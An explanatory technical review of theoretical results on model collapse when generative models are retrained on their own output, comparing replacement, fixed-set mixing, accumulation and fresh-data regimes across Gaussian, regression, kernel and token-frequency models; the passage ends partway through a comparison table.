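# Does mixing real with synthetic data prevent model collapse? Theoretical results for linear, Gaussian, kernel and generalised linear models

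## Model collapse and why it happens without real data (2023 to 2024)

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when generative models are trained repeatedly on data produced by earlier models. A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and draws new examples from it. Developers gather training data from the web, where generated text and images circulate, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described the effect as the disappearance of the original distribution's tails, meaning its rare cases. They found it in language models, in variational autoencoders (neural networks that compress images and regenerate them) and in mixtures of Gaussian distributions. In one run, they prompted successive generations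 of a small language model, OPT-125m, with a passage about medieval church builders. The first model continued with muddled text about church architecture, and the model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits.

One proposed remedy is to include real data, meaning data from the distribution the model should learn, in every round of training. Some theorists have proved that this prevents collapse, and others have proved that it does not. These results are compatible because they differ in how the real data are added, the type of model and the definition of "collapse".

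Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use a classification from the earlier literature with three kinds of error that build up over the rounds. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, in which a rare event may not appear. Functional expressivity error arises when no member of the model family matches the true distribution. Functional approximation error comes from the fitting procedure, for instance from a penalty that favours smooth functions.

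### The training loop and its four data regimes

Round 1 fits a model to n real data points. That model generates m synthetic points, a new model trains on a dataset that contains them, and the cycle repeats:

real data → model 1 → synthetic data → model 2 → synthetic data → model 3 → …

From round 2 on, researchers have studied four ways of composing the training set.

| Regime | Training set in round t | Share of real data | Real points collected by round t |
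|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | m points from model t − 1 | 0 | n |
| Fixed-set mixing | the original n real points, plus m points from model t − 1 | n/(n + m) | n |
| Accumulation | the original n real points, plus m points from each of models 1 to t − 1 | n/(n + (t − 1)m), falling towards 0 | n |
| Fresh-data mixing | n newly collected real points, plus m points from model t − 1 | n/(n + m) | tn |

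The names for these training schemes vary from paper to paper. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) repeats an influential set of three: the fully synthetic loop (replacement), the fresh data loop (fresh-data mixing) and the synthetic augmentation loop. The last covers any scheme that adds synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, so it can mean either fixed-set mixing or accumulation. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) uses "data cycle" instead of "loop".

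In a training set of n real and m synthetic points, the share of real data is k/(1 + k), where k = n/m. Pooling the two sources weights every point equally, so the total weight w on real data equals that share. A modeller can also choose w freely by averaging the loss separately over the real and synthetic points, then adding the two averages with weights w and 1 − w.

### The statistical models

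Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a probability model. It picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For a Gaussian (normal) distribution, it estimates the mean as the average of the data and the variance as the average squared distance from that mean. With n independent observations, this variance estimate is too small, averaging (n − 1)/n times the true variance, because the fitted mean lies closer to the data than the true mean does. Dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias. The average of n independent observations, each with variance V, has variance V/n.

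Linear regression models a response y as x·β plus noise with variance σ², where x is a vector of d inputs and β is a vector of d coefficients. Ordinary least squares chooses β to minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of β to that sum, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. This introduces bias but makes the fit less sensitive to noise. Test error in this literature is usually the expected squared difference between the fitted prediction and the true value x·β on a new real input, excluding the unpredictable noise. Synthetic data in regression are inputs labelled by a fitted model, normally with fresh noise added.

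A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two data points are. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new point and the training points. It is equivalent to ridge regression on a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from x. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps into a smooth density. The bandwidth sets the width of the bumps.

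Generalised linear models apply a fixed function to the linear combination x·β to obtain the expected response. In linear regression, the expected response is x·β itself. Logistic regression gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome as 1/(1 + exp(−x·β)), and Poisson regression gives the expected count as exp(x·β). Unlike linear regression, most generalised linear models have no closed-form maximum likelihood estimate, so theorems about them tend to describe large samples.

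### What papers mean by collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues annotated 28 papers and counted eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase relative to training on real data, and growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the learned distribution: its variance shrinks to zero, its separate clusters merge or vanish, its tails vanish, or it begins to produce data that the original distribution would not. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, the relation between error and the amount of training data. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and some switched between several definitions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) still described the field as lacking a general definition.

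For the theorems on mixing, four meanings matter most:

- Divergence. With a fixed sample size, the expected error grows without limit as the rounds continue.
- Vanishing variance. The fitted distribution narrows to a point, so that the model generates near-copies of one example.
- Statistical inconsistency. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, say that a model collapses if, for some distance δ > 0, the probability that the fitted parameter lies at least δ from the truth tends to 1 when first the number of rounds and then the sample size goes to infinity. More data per round does not rescue such a loop.
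- A worse scaling law. Error falls more slowly with additional data than it would with real data, or stops falling. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies the term to an error floor, which remains as long as the synthetic share does not vanish.

Whether a result counts as model collapse depends on the definition. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator in a synthetic augmentation loop and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked at the same figure and concluded that the loop had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Linear regression under replacement also counts as collapse under one definition but not another. Its error diverges, but its variance does not vanish, because the set-up adds noise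 of the same variance σ² to the labels in every round.

### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

The simplest case of replacement is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and variance V. Every round fits a Gaussian to n points (so m = n), using the sample mean and the unbiased sample variance. The points are real in round 1 and synthetic afterwards.

The mean fitted in round t equals the mean fitted in round t − 1 plus a sampling error. Given the previous model, this error averages zero and has variance V(t − 1)/n, where V(t − 1) is the variance that round t − 1 fitted. The unbiased estimate keeps its expected value from round to round, so V(t − 1) equals V on average. The errors of different rounds are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up:

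expected squared error of the mean after t rounds = V/n + V/n + … + V/n = tV/n

After round 1, the loop no longer uses the true mean, so nothing pulls the estimate back towards it. When the variance is known and fixed, as in the first example of Xu and colleagues, the fitted mean follows an ordinary random walk.

Errors in the variance multiply from round to round. Each round multiplies the fitted variance by an independent random factor Q, a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom divided by n − 1, which has mean 1 and variance 2/(n − 1). The expected variance therefore stays at V, but the typical variance shrinks. Similarly, if a gambler's stake is equally likely to grow or fall by half at each turn, its expected value stays the same, but one win and one loss leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. The logarithm of Q has a negative average, about −1/(n − 1). By the law of large numbers,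 the logarithm of the fitted variance therefore falls at a steady average rate, and the variance goes to zero with probability one.

Its squared error explodes at the same time. The mean of Q² is 1 + 2/(n − 1), so the expected squared error of the variance after t rounds is

V² × [(1 + 2/(n − 1))^t − 1]

which grows exponentially. Xu and colleagues prove both statements for a Gaussian with a known mean, where n takes the place of n − 1. For n = 100 the formulas give the following values (this reference's own calculation, as are the other figures for this example unless a source is named).

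| n = 100 | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variance, relative to V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median variance, relative to V | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| Expected squared error of the variance, relative to V² | 0.22 | 6.4 | 490 million |
| Expected squared error of the mean, relative to V | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

After 1,000 rounds, about one run in 80 has a variance above its starting value. About half of the expected variance comes from roughly four runs in a million, in which the variance has grown more than 20,000-fold. Xu and colleagues simulated the process 10,000 times with n = 100 and a true variance of 1. The share of runs with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10% after 100 rounds to over 70% after 500. The largest variance exceeded 10,000, and the average squared error exceeded 12,000. The exact expected squared error is about 20,000, and the gap is unsurprising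 because the average depends heavily on a few runs. Xu and colleagues define collapse using probabilities because, they argue, a developer of language models sees one run, not the average over thousands.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* proves a more general version in its supplement, where the starting distribution need not be Gaussian and the data may have several dimensions. The error is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two one-dimensional Gaussians is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The expected error goes to infinity, while the fitted covariance goes to zero almost surely.

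As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the error in this theorem diverges only because the fitted mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. They also write that the part of the distance due to the variance goes to zero, which is incorrect in one dimension. There, that part tends to V in almost every run because the fitted standard deviation shrinks to zero. Its expected value stays below 2V, so it still cannot cause the divergence.

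The drift in a single run also differs from the average drift. Once the variance is tiny, the mean moves in tiny steps and effectively stops. For large n and many rounds, its final distance from μ, in units of the original standard deviation, follows a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a median absolute value of 0.82 and infinite variance. A typical run therefore ends less than one original standard deviation from the true mean and generates copies of a single value. The expected squared error of 10V comes from the rare runs in which the variance becomes very large.

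How fast this happens depends on n. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied maximum likelihood, which divides by n and so shrinks the variance a little further in each round. They found that the standard deviation falls to zero in roughly n rounds. For word frequencies, the time until a word disappears is approximately proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that total collapse is a remote threat. In a model with finitely many outcomes, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome survives is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of diversity) of the starting distribution. With the quadrillion or so tokens of public text, this could take trillions of models. They also call replacement unrealistic, since the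 text on the internet is still there after a model is trained. Both points count against predictions of total collapse, but less against the loss of rare items, which disappear early according to the result of Suresh and colleagues.

Larger synthetic samples slow the decay. If round s uses n(s) points and the variance is held fixed, the squared error of the mean is V times the sum of 1/n(s) over all rounds. If n(s) grows in proportion to s, the error grows logarithmically instead of linearly, but still without bound. Xu and colleagues calculate that the error stays below 2V/n if the sample size doubles every round. Growth like s^(1 + a) with a > 0 also keeps the error bounded. A biased estimator can require faster growth. If each round adds a bias of order 1/√n(s) in a constant direction, n(s) must grow faster than s², because the biases add up, while random errors partly cancel. Gerstgrasser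 and colleagues tested growing synthetic datasets on small language models trained on children's stories and found that performance still degraded, but more slowly.

### Linear and kernel regression

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, carried the analysis over to regression. In their loop the inputs always come from the true input distribution, a Gaussian with mean zero, and only the labels are synthetic. Each round draws n inputs, labels them with the previous model, adds noise of variance σ², and fits a new model by ordinary least squares. With X for the n × d table of inputs in round t and ε for that round's noise, the fitted coefficients follow

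β(t) = β(t − 1) + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, starting from the true coefficients β(0) = β

As with the Gaussian mean, each round adds an independent error that averages zero. For Gaussian inputs the expected contribution of one round to the test error is σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided that n is at least d + 2. After t rounds, counting the first fit to real data as round 1, the test error is therefore

t × σ²d/(n − d − 1)

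The test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When n is much larger than d, the formula is close to tσ²d/n, which is the Gaussian result tV/n counted once for each coefficient. Gerstgrasser and colleagues state the formula in this exact form before proving that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed bound.

The damage can be large from the start. One illustration in the paper has d = 300, generators that train on 600 points with noise variance 0.04, and a final model that trains on 1,000 points with noise variance 0.01. Without a penalty, the final model would have a test error of about 0.0043 on real data, and every synthetic round adds about 0.040, more than nine times as much (own calculation). Dohmatob and colleagues also compare the loop with a model that always predicts zero. The fitted model becomes the worse of the two after roughly S(n − d)/d rounds, where S is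 the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. (The printed condition has the factor (n − d)/d upside down.)

Synthetic labels also change the scaling law. Suppose a final model trains on N points labelled by the last in a chain of g fitted models, each trained on n points. For fixed d and large samples, its error is about σ²d/N + gσ²d/n. As N grows, this error levels off at gσ²d/n, whereas with real labels the second term is absent and the error falls to zero.

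Ridge regression softens the effect. In the paper's set-up only the final model uses a penalty, and its test error is the usual bias and variance of ridge regression plus gσ²ρ. The factor ρ falls as the penalty λ rises. For fixed d and large N it is approximately

ρ = (1/(n − d)) × the sum over j of (s_j/(s_j + λ))²

where s_j is the variance of the inputs along their j-th principal direction. A stronger penalty makes the error grow more slowly with g, at the price of more bias, so some intermediate value of λ is best. For any fixed λ the growth remains linear. A modeller who raises λ as the chain lengthens can keep the error bounded, but in the limit only by predicting zero.

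Dohmatob and colleagues work out the best penalty when the variances s_j decay as a power of j, a common model of natural data. For noisy real data, the error then falls as N^(−c), where the exponent c is between 0 and 1 and depends on the decay and on the difficulty of the target. Suppose instead that the data are synthetic, the final labels carry no fresh noise, g stays fixed and N is at least n. The lowest attainable error is then of order n^(−c), about the same as from training on n noisy real points, however large N is. The penalty that is optimal for real data gives a higher error, which increases with N whenever n is smaller than about N^(1 − c).

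These results extend to kernel ridge regression, because it is ridge regression on the features that the kernel defines. The proof assumes that those features are Gaussian, which is an idealisation, so the theory was also tested on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with two common kernels. The test error on synthetic labels stopped falling as the sample grew, as the theory predicts. In two-layer neural networks with the first layer frozen, which makes the network a linear model on fixed features, the error grew linearly with the number of rounds. With both layers trained, it grew almost quadratically, so the linear formula is better read as a lower bound for networks that learn their own features.

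When n is smaller than d, a different failure occurs, even without label noise. The fit can recover only the part of β that lies in the span of its n inputs, and it sets the rest to zero. If every round draws new inputs with equal variance in all directions, the squared length of the coefficient vector is multiplied by about n/d each time. With n = d/2, about a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. The model converges exponentially fast to predicting zero, which is the regression counterpart of the Gaussian's vanishing variance. If all rounds reuse the same inputs, the loss occurs only in the first round.

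### Density estimation in a kernel space

In the Gaussian model and in regression with n larger than d, sampling error is the only cause of collapse, so infinitely many samples per round would prevent it. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* contains an example where infinitely many samples would not prevent collapse. The model is a density built as a weighted sum of kernel functions at fixed points. Each round fits a new density to samples from the previous one, balancing closeness to the data against a penalty on roughness.

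The calculation splits the density into independent components, each with a roughness r, and lets the sample size go to infinity. In expectation, a round with penalty strength c multiplies each component by 1/(1 + cr). These factors compound, so rough components fade much faster than smooth ones. With c = 0.1 in every round, a component with r = 1 keeps 15% of its size after 20 rounds, and one with r = 10 keeps a millionth (own calculation). Fine detail disappears first, and fewer and fewer components make up most of the density. The argument comes from work by Mobahi and colleagues on self-distillation, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own predictions. The paper also derives a minimum number of rounds before the fit can shrink to zero. That number is larger when the fit must follow the data closely and when the components differ little in roughness.

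The argument describes sampling only loosely. The estimated function need not be positive or integrate to one, as a density must, and the formula describes only its average. However, rescaling the function to integrate to one would not change the relative sizes of its components, so the fit would still favour smooth ones. This preference comes from the penalty, and a larger synthetic sample does not correct it.

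## Keeping the original real data in every round (2023 to 2025)

Fixed-set mixing, the simplest way to keep real data in the loop, reuses the original real dataset in every round. Two early papers drew opposite conclusions about it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023) concluded that a fixed real dataset only delays the loss of quality. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loop can settle close to the best available model. Much of the disagreement disappears once a rise in error is distinguished from divergence, because the error under fixed-set mixing can rise above the first model's and then stop rising.

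### Experiments with image generators

Alemohammad and colleagues compared replacement, the synthetic augmentation loop and fresh-data mixing, training every model from scratch. In their main experiments, they trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. They also trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images. A lower FID is better. They also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

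Under replacement, FID rose while precision and recall fell. Keeping all the real images slowed these changes but did not prevent them. However, the two main tests of the synthetic augmentation loop used different regimes. The StyleGAN2 test used accumulation. Each round added 70,000 images to a pool of synthetic images from all earlier models, so by round 6 only a sixth of the training set was real. In this test, the error doubled and then levelled off. The MNIST test used fixed-set mixing, with 60,000 real and 60,000 synthetic images per round, and FID rose there too. When the team repeated the MNIST test with accumulation, quality declined more slowly.

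Many of the runs also used biased sampling, a common practice that favours typical, high-quality images over varied ones. This kept precision up but made recall fall faster. In the Gaussian version of the experiment, the synthetic points come from a distribution whose variance is b times the fitted variance, with b below 1. If a modeller averages the real and synthetic variance estimates with weights w and 1 − w, the expected fitted variance tends to wV/(1 − (1 − w)b), which is 0.83V for w = 0.5 and b = 0.8 (own calculation). The shortfall is the same for any sample size, and fresh real data at the same weight would not remove it. Part of the decline in the biased runs therefore comes from the sampling bias rather than from limited data.

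With fresh real data, the error settled at a level that did not depend on the first model. In one test, a 100-dimensional Gaussian model received 100 new real and 900 synthetic points per round, and it reached the same error whether the first model had trained on 100 or 1,000 real points. A diffusion model on MNIST behaved similarly with 2,000 new real and 2,000 synthetic images per round.

To compare the regimes, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated an effective sample size, the number of real points that would give the same error without any synthetic data. In the Gaussian simulations with fresh data and unbiased sampling, it was always larger than n. With biased sampling, it was larger only up to a certain amount of synthetic data. With a fixed real dataset, it was smaller than n except in some cases with biased sampling and fewer real points than the dimension d. Biased sampling shrinks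 the fitted variance, which can act like a penalty when there are too few real points to determine the fit well. The fresh-data loop uses more real points in total, so its results are not directly comparable with those for fixed data.

### The Gaussian mean with a fixed real sample

The mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with known variance V shows exactly what a fixed real sample does. Let A be the average of the n original real points. In each round, the previous model generates m synthetic points, and the new mean gives weight w to A and weight 1 − w to the synthetic average. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study this weighted update with a new real sample in every round. With a fixed sample, A never changes, and the update is (own calculation, as are the other results for this example)

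mean(t) = wA + (1 − w) × [mean(t − 1) + e(t)], starting from mean(1) = A

where e(t) is the sampling error of the synthetic average and has variance V/m. Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap between the fitted mean and the real average:

mean(t) − A = (1 − w) × [mean(t − 1) − A + e(t)]

Each round adds some noise to the gap and then shrinks the result by the factor 1 − w. The variance g of the gap therefore approaches the value at which g = (1 − w)² × (g + V/m). The real average has its own error, with variance V/n, which is uncorrelated with the gap. Adding the two gives the limiting expected squared error:

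V/n + (1 − w)²/(1 − (1 − w)²) × V/m

For n = m = 100 and w = 0.5, the error is 0.01V in round 1, 0.0125V in round 2 and 0.0131V in round 3, and it levels off at 0.0133V. Under replacement, it would be 0.03V in round 3 and keep growing.

| Weight w on the real sample (n = m = 100) | Limiting error, relative to V | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 0.0229 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.0133 | 75 |
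| 0.75 | 0.0107 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 0.0101 | 99 |
| 1 (no synthetic data) | 0.0100 | 100 |

Pooling sets w = n/(n + m), and the limiting error becomes

(V/n) × (1 + m/(n + 2m))

This stays below 1.5V/n however large m is. Pooling a fixed real sample with synthetic data therefore reduces the effective sample size by at most a third, even as the real share falls towards zero. A very small real share is harmless here because a large synthetic sample reproduces the previous mean almost exactly, so each round adds little noise.

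The best choice in this example is w = 1, which ignores the synthetic data. The loop made the synthetic points from the real sample and random noise, so they add no information about the true mean to a model that already has that sample. He and colleagues make the same point about every scheme that starts from one fixed batch of real data. They compare it with bootstrapping, which resamples a dataset to estimate variability but cannot add information to it. But with fresh real data, their best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1.

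Mixing therefore leaves the error higher than with real data alone, but the error does not diverge, and it falls to zero as n and m grow. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes the same pattern for image generators, where mixing can stop the divergence but leaves the error above that of the first model. However, the paper also reports that a training algorithm called SIMS prevented the decline altogether in a synthetic augmentation loop, without outside information. Both results can hold because the first Gaussian model already extracts everything the real sample contains about the mean, while a neural network may not extract everything from its data, which leaves room for a better training method to help.

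### A stability theorem for likelihood-based models

Bertrand and colleagues extended the idea of a pull towards the real data to any model fitted by maximum likelihood. Let θ* be the parameters that best fit the real distribution. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The expected log-likelihood on real data has a proper peak at θ*, where it curves downwards with strength at least a in every direction.
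- Near θ*, the curvature of the log-likelihood changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit.
- The first model is already close to θ*. The theorem does not specify how close it must be.

The model family may be imperfect. Let D be the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real distribution and the best model in the family, meaning the average distance by which probability must move to turn one into the other. With infinitely many samples from both sources in the ratio m/n, the parameters converge to θ* if

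(m/n) × (1 + LD/a) < 1/2

The proof first shows that θ* is a fixed point, meaning that retraining from θ* gives θ* again. By definition, θ* maximises the expected likelihood of real data. It also maximises the expected likelihood of data generated by the model at θ*, because no distribution fits such data better than the one that produced them. θ* is therefore also optimal for any mixture of the two.

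If r is the left-hand side of the condition, then to a first approximation each round multiplies a small deviation from θ* by at most r/(1 − r). This bound is below 1 exactly when r is below 1/2, and small deviations then shrink. If the model family contains the real distribution, then D = 0 and the condition becomes n > 2m, so more than two-thirds of the data must be real.

This condition is sufficient for convergence, and Bertrand and colleagues left open whether it is necessary, but it is stricter than it needs to be. For D = 0, the exact factor is m/(n + m), the synthetic share, as in the Gaussian example. With one synthetic point for every four real ones, this factor is 1/5, whereas the theorem's bound is 1/3. More generally, the exact factors have the form (m/n)u/(1 + (m/n)u), where u is a non-negative ratio between the curvatures on synthetic and real data, and they are below 1 for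 every finite m/n (own calculation). With infinite samples, any fixed positive share of real data therefore ensures convergence from a sufficiently close start, although a small share can make it slow.

For finite samples, the paper also assumes that one round of training lands within a small distance of the infinite-sample result. This distance is an optimisation error plus a sampling error of order 1/√n. If each round multiplies the distance from θ* by at most q, the new errors add up to at most 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) times the error of a single round. The sampling term also grows with the square root of log t, because the guarantee must hold in all t rounds at once. The model therefore stays near θ*, but the theorem does not show that it improves on a model trained on real data alone, which also has a sampling error of order 1/√n.

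Bertrand and colleagues trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and a diffusion model called EDM on both CIFAR-10 and a set of 70,000 faces at 64 × 64 pixels. They retrained each model 20 times. Each retraining continued from the previous model and processed a million images for CIFAR-10 or 1.4 million for the faces, whatever the synthetic share. Training on synthetic data alone diverged in every case. With mixing, EDM was stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio tested, up to one synthetic image per real image. On the faces, it was stable for ratios below 0.5, but its FID could diverge at a ratio of 1. In a smaller test with 1,000 two-dimensional points and 50 runs, the distance from the true distribution levelled off at ratios of 0.5 and 1.

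These experiments differ from those of Alemohammad and colleagues in method as well as result. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* points out that Alemohammad and colleagues retrained from scratch, while these experiments used fine-tuning of an existing model. Fine-tuning starts each round near the previous solution, as the theorem assumes, and gives the model further passes over the real data. The stable runs are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning is stable with a sizeable share of real data, but weaker evidence about models trained from scratch.

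### Word frequencies in a simple language model

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from the preceding context. The model estimates each token's probability as its share of the training examples with that context. The analysis fixes one context, so n is the number of real examples with that context and m is the number of synthetic ones.

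They measured diversity through S, the expected sum of the squared token probabilities, so 1 − S is the chance that two tokens drawn from the model differ. Under replacement with m examples per round, this chance shrinks steadily:

1 − S(t) = (1 − 1/m)^t × (1 − S(0))

With m = 100, only 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds. Eventually, the model produces a single token forever, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse. Each token's probability of being the one that survives equals its original frequency, so the survivor is usually a common token. They proved that the expected time to total collapse is at least of order m and at most of order m², and their simulations suggest it is close to order m.

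Fixed-set mixing stops this decline. The paper's exact formula for S under pooling gives a limiting diversity equal to the first model's divided by 1 + m/(n(n + 2m)) (own simplification). Even with unlimited synthetic data, the loss is at most one part in 2n + 1, about 0.5% for n = 100. The correction has the same form as for the Gaussian mean, because a token's frequency is also an average.

Their second theorem seems much more pessimistic. It bounds the distance between the first model and later models, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. The bound guarantees that this distance stays small only if m grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Seddik and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should be exponentially scarcer than real data.

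That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem gives only a very loose upper bound. One of their simulations has 100 real and 10 synthetic examples per round and a vocabulary of 600 tokens, 52 of which have positive probability. The theorem then bounds the distance by about 25,000, although the distance can never exceed 2. Their exact result for S gives a much tighter bound. The expected squared distance between a later model and the first, summed over tokens, equals S(t) − S(1), which is below 1/(2n) for any m. With the simulation's values, S(t) − S(1) limits the expected sum of absolute differences to about 0.2 (own calculations). The loop therefore stays close to its first model when the real sample is large relative to the number of possible tokens, however much synthetic data is added.

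Seddik and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on the works of Shakespeare, character by character. They treated a trained model as the true distribution, so its successors could in principle reproduce it exactly. Averaged over 300 contexts, later models' distance from the first successor kept growing when synthetic data replaced the original data, but remained stable when the two were mixed.

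### Recursive stability and a constant share of real data

In fixed-set mixing, all synthetic data depend on the same real dataset, so the training examples are not independent and standard theorems about learning from samples do not apply directly. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, handle this dependence with a property they call recursive stability. The loop is recursively stable if replacing one example in the original real dataset and rerunning all the rounds changes the final model's output only a little.

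Their theorem keeps the size N of the mixed dataset and its real share w constant. It bounds the gap between a model's average loss on its training set and its expected loss on new real data. One part of this bound comes from the drift of the generated distribution away from the real one. In each round, the generator introduces a new error, and mixing multiplies the accumulated drift by 1 − w. After t rounds, the bound on the drift is proportional to

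(1 − (1 − w)^t)/w

times the error of a single round. As w approaches zero, this factor approaches t, which is the linear growth known from replacement. For a constant w, it never exceeds 1/w. A real share of 10% thus limits it to 10, and a share of 50% limits it to 2. The single-round error depends on the type of model. Fu and colleagues cite a rate of N^(−1/4) for diffusion models, so with a constant real share the drift vanishes as the datasets grow. The rest of the bound depends on recursive stability and on how sensitive the final training algorithm is to single examples. This is more general than the result of Bertrand and colleagues, which requires maximum likelihood and a start near the optimum.

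The main application is to transformers that learn in context, meaning that they predict from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters. In each round, the transformer labels new inputs, and a mixture of these and the real examples forms the next prompt. For a transformer with L layers, the effect of changing one real example is at most of order

(1 − w)^t × B^((t + 1)L)/(2N + 1), with B = (1 + 2W)exp(2W)

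where W limits the size of the attention weights, which govern how strongly tokens influence each other. A real share of 1 − B^(−L) is enough to stop this bound from growing exponentially with t.

The share of real data that suffices is constant, but it can be close to 100%. For six layers, the depth Fu and colleagues use as an example, it is about 90% if W = 0.1 and 99.996% if W = 0.5 (own calculation). The theorem gives only an upper bound, so real transformers may need much less.

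Fu and colleagues also bound the error when the training set keeps the synthetic data from all earlier rounds. Adding more synthetic data reduces the sampling error on the mixed dataset but increases the drift from the real distribution, and the amount that balances the two is larger when the real dataset is smaller. The bound contains the factor t! × B^((t + 1)L), which grows faster than exponentially, so it gives no useful guarantee over many rounds when the real dataset is fixed.

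## Accumulating all past data in linear regression and exponential families (2024)

Accumulation trains each round on all the data produced so far, so developers don't have to separate the original data from earlier models' output in every round, as fixed-set mixing requires. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in April 2024 that this is closer to how web data grow. The training sets of Meta's Llama language models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that the test error of linear regression stays bounded under accumulation, even though the real share of the training set falls towards zero.

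### The linear regression theorem

The theorem uses the regression loop of Dohmatob and colleagues with two changes. Every round relabels the same n inputs instead of drawing new ones, and the new points join a growing pool instead of replacing the earlier ones. The next model trains on the whole pool with equal weights, so in round t it sees tn points, of which a share 1/t is real. For n of at least d + 2, the expected test error after t rounds is exactly

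σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, so the expected error is at most 64.5% above the first model's, however many rounds follow. The theorem assumes inputs with equal variance in all directions, but the proof works for any invertible covariance (own calculation).

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the formula by induction, and there is a shorter way to see it. Because all batches share the same inputs, least squares on the pool returns the average of the coefficients that the batches would give separately. The first t − 1 batches average to β(t − 1), the previous model. The newest batch alone would give β(t − 1) + u(t), where u(t) is the estimation error caused by its label noise. Hence

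β(t) = ((t − 1)/t) × β(t − 1) + (1/t) × [β(t − 1) + u(t)] = β(t − 1) + u(t)/t

Round t thus adds only 1/t of the usual estimation error, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/t². These contributions add up to the sum in the theorem. Under replacement, each u(t) enters at full weight.

With d = 10, n = 111 and σ² = 1, each round of replacement adds 10/100 = 0.1 to the error, which reaches 2.0 after twenty rounds. With accumulation, the error is 0.160 after twenty rounds and never exceeds 0.1645. This is still higher than the 0.1 from a model fitted only to the real data, so adding the synthetic points increases the error. In the limit, the accumulated pool gives the same error as about 72 real points, although it contains 111 (own calculation). Fixed-set mixing with n = m gives a slightly lower error here, levelling off at 0.133, because the real share stays at one half.

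The constant π²/6 depends on batches of equal size. If each synthetic batch has m points, the sum becomes, for large samples,

1 + nm × [1/(n + m)² + 1/(n + 2m)² + …]

which tends to 1.14 for m = 10n and to 1.95 for m = n/10 (own calculation). Large batches do less damage, as in fixed-set mixing. For the mean of a Gaussian, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that no sequence of batch sizes can raise the expected squared error above twice its first value.

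### More data or retained data

Accumulation differs from replacement in two ways: the training set grows, and old data stay in it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues separated the two with a control that they credit to Dohmatob and colleagues. In round t, the control discards everything and trains on tn new points from the previous model. Its error is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

where the sum is roughly log t + 0.58, the same logarithmic growth as for the Gaussian mean. The control trains on as many points as accumulation, but all tn of them carry new noise, and averaging reduces the variance of that noise by a factor of t. Under accumulation only n of the tn points carry new noise, so the factor is t². The retained points add nothing, because their noise is already part of the previous model.

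This control removes the old synthetic data along with the real data. A loop that discards the real data after round 1 but keeps every synthetic batch isolates the effect of the real data. For this loop, the same argument as before gives β(t) = β(t − 1) + u(t)/(t − 1) from round 2 on, and the error stays below 2.645 times its first value. The table compares the four loops for d = 10, n = 111 and σ² = 1 (own calculation).

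| Round | Replacement | Replacement with tn points | Accumulation without the real data | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
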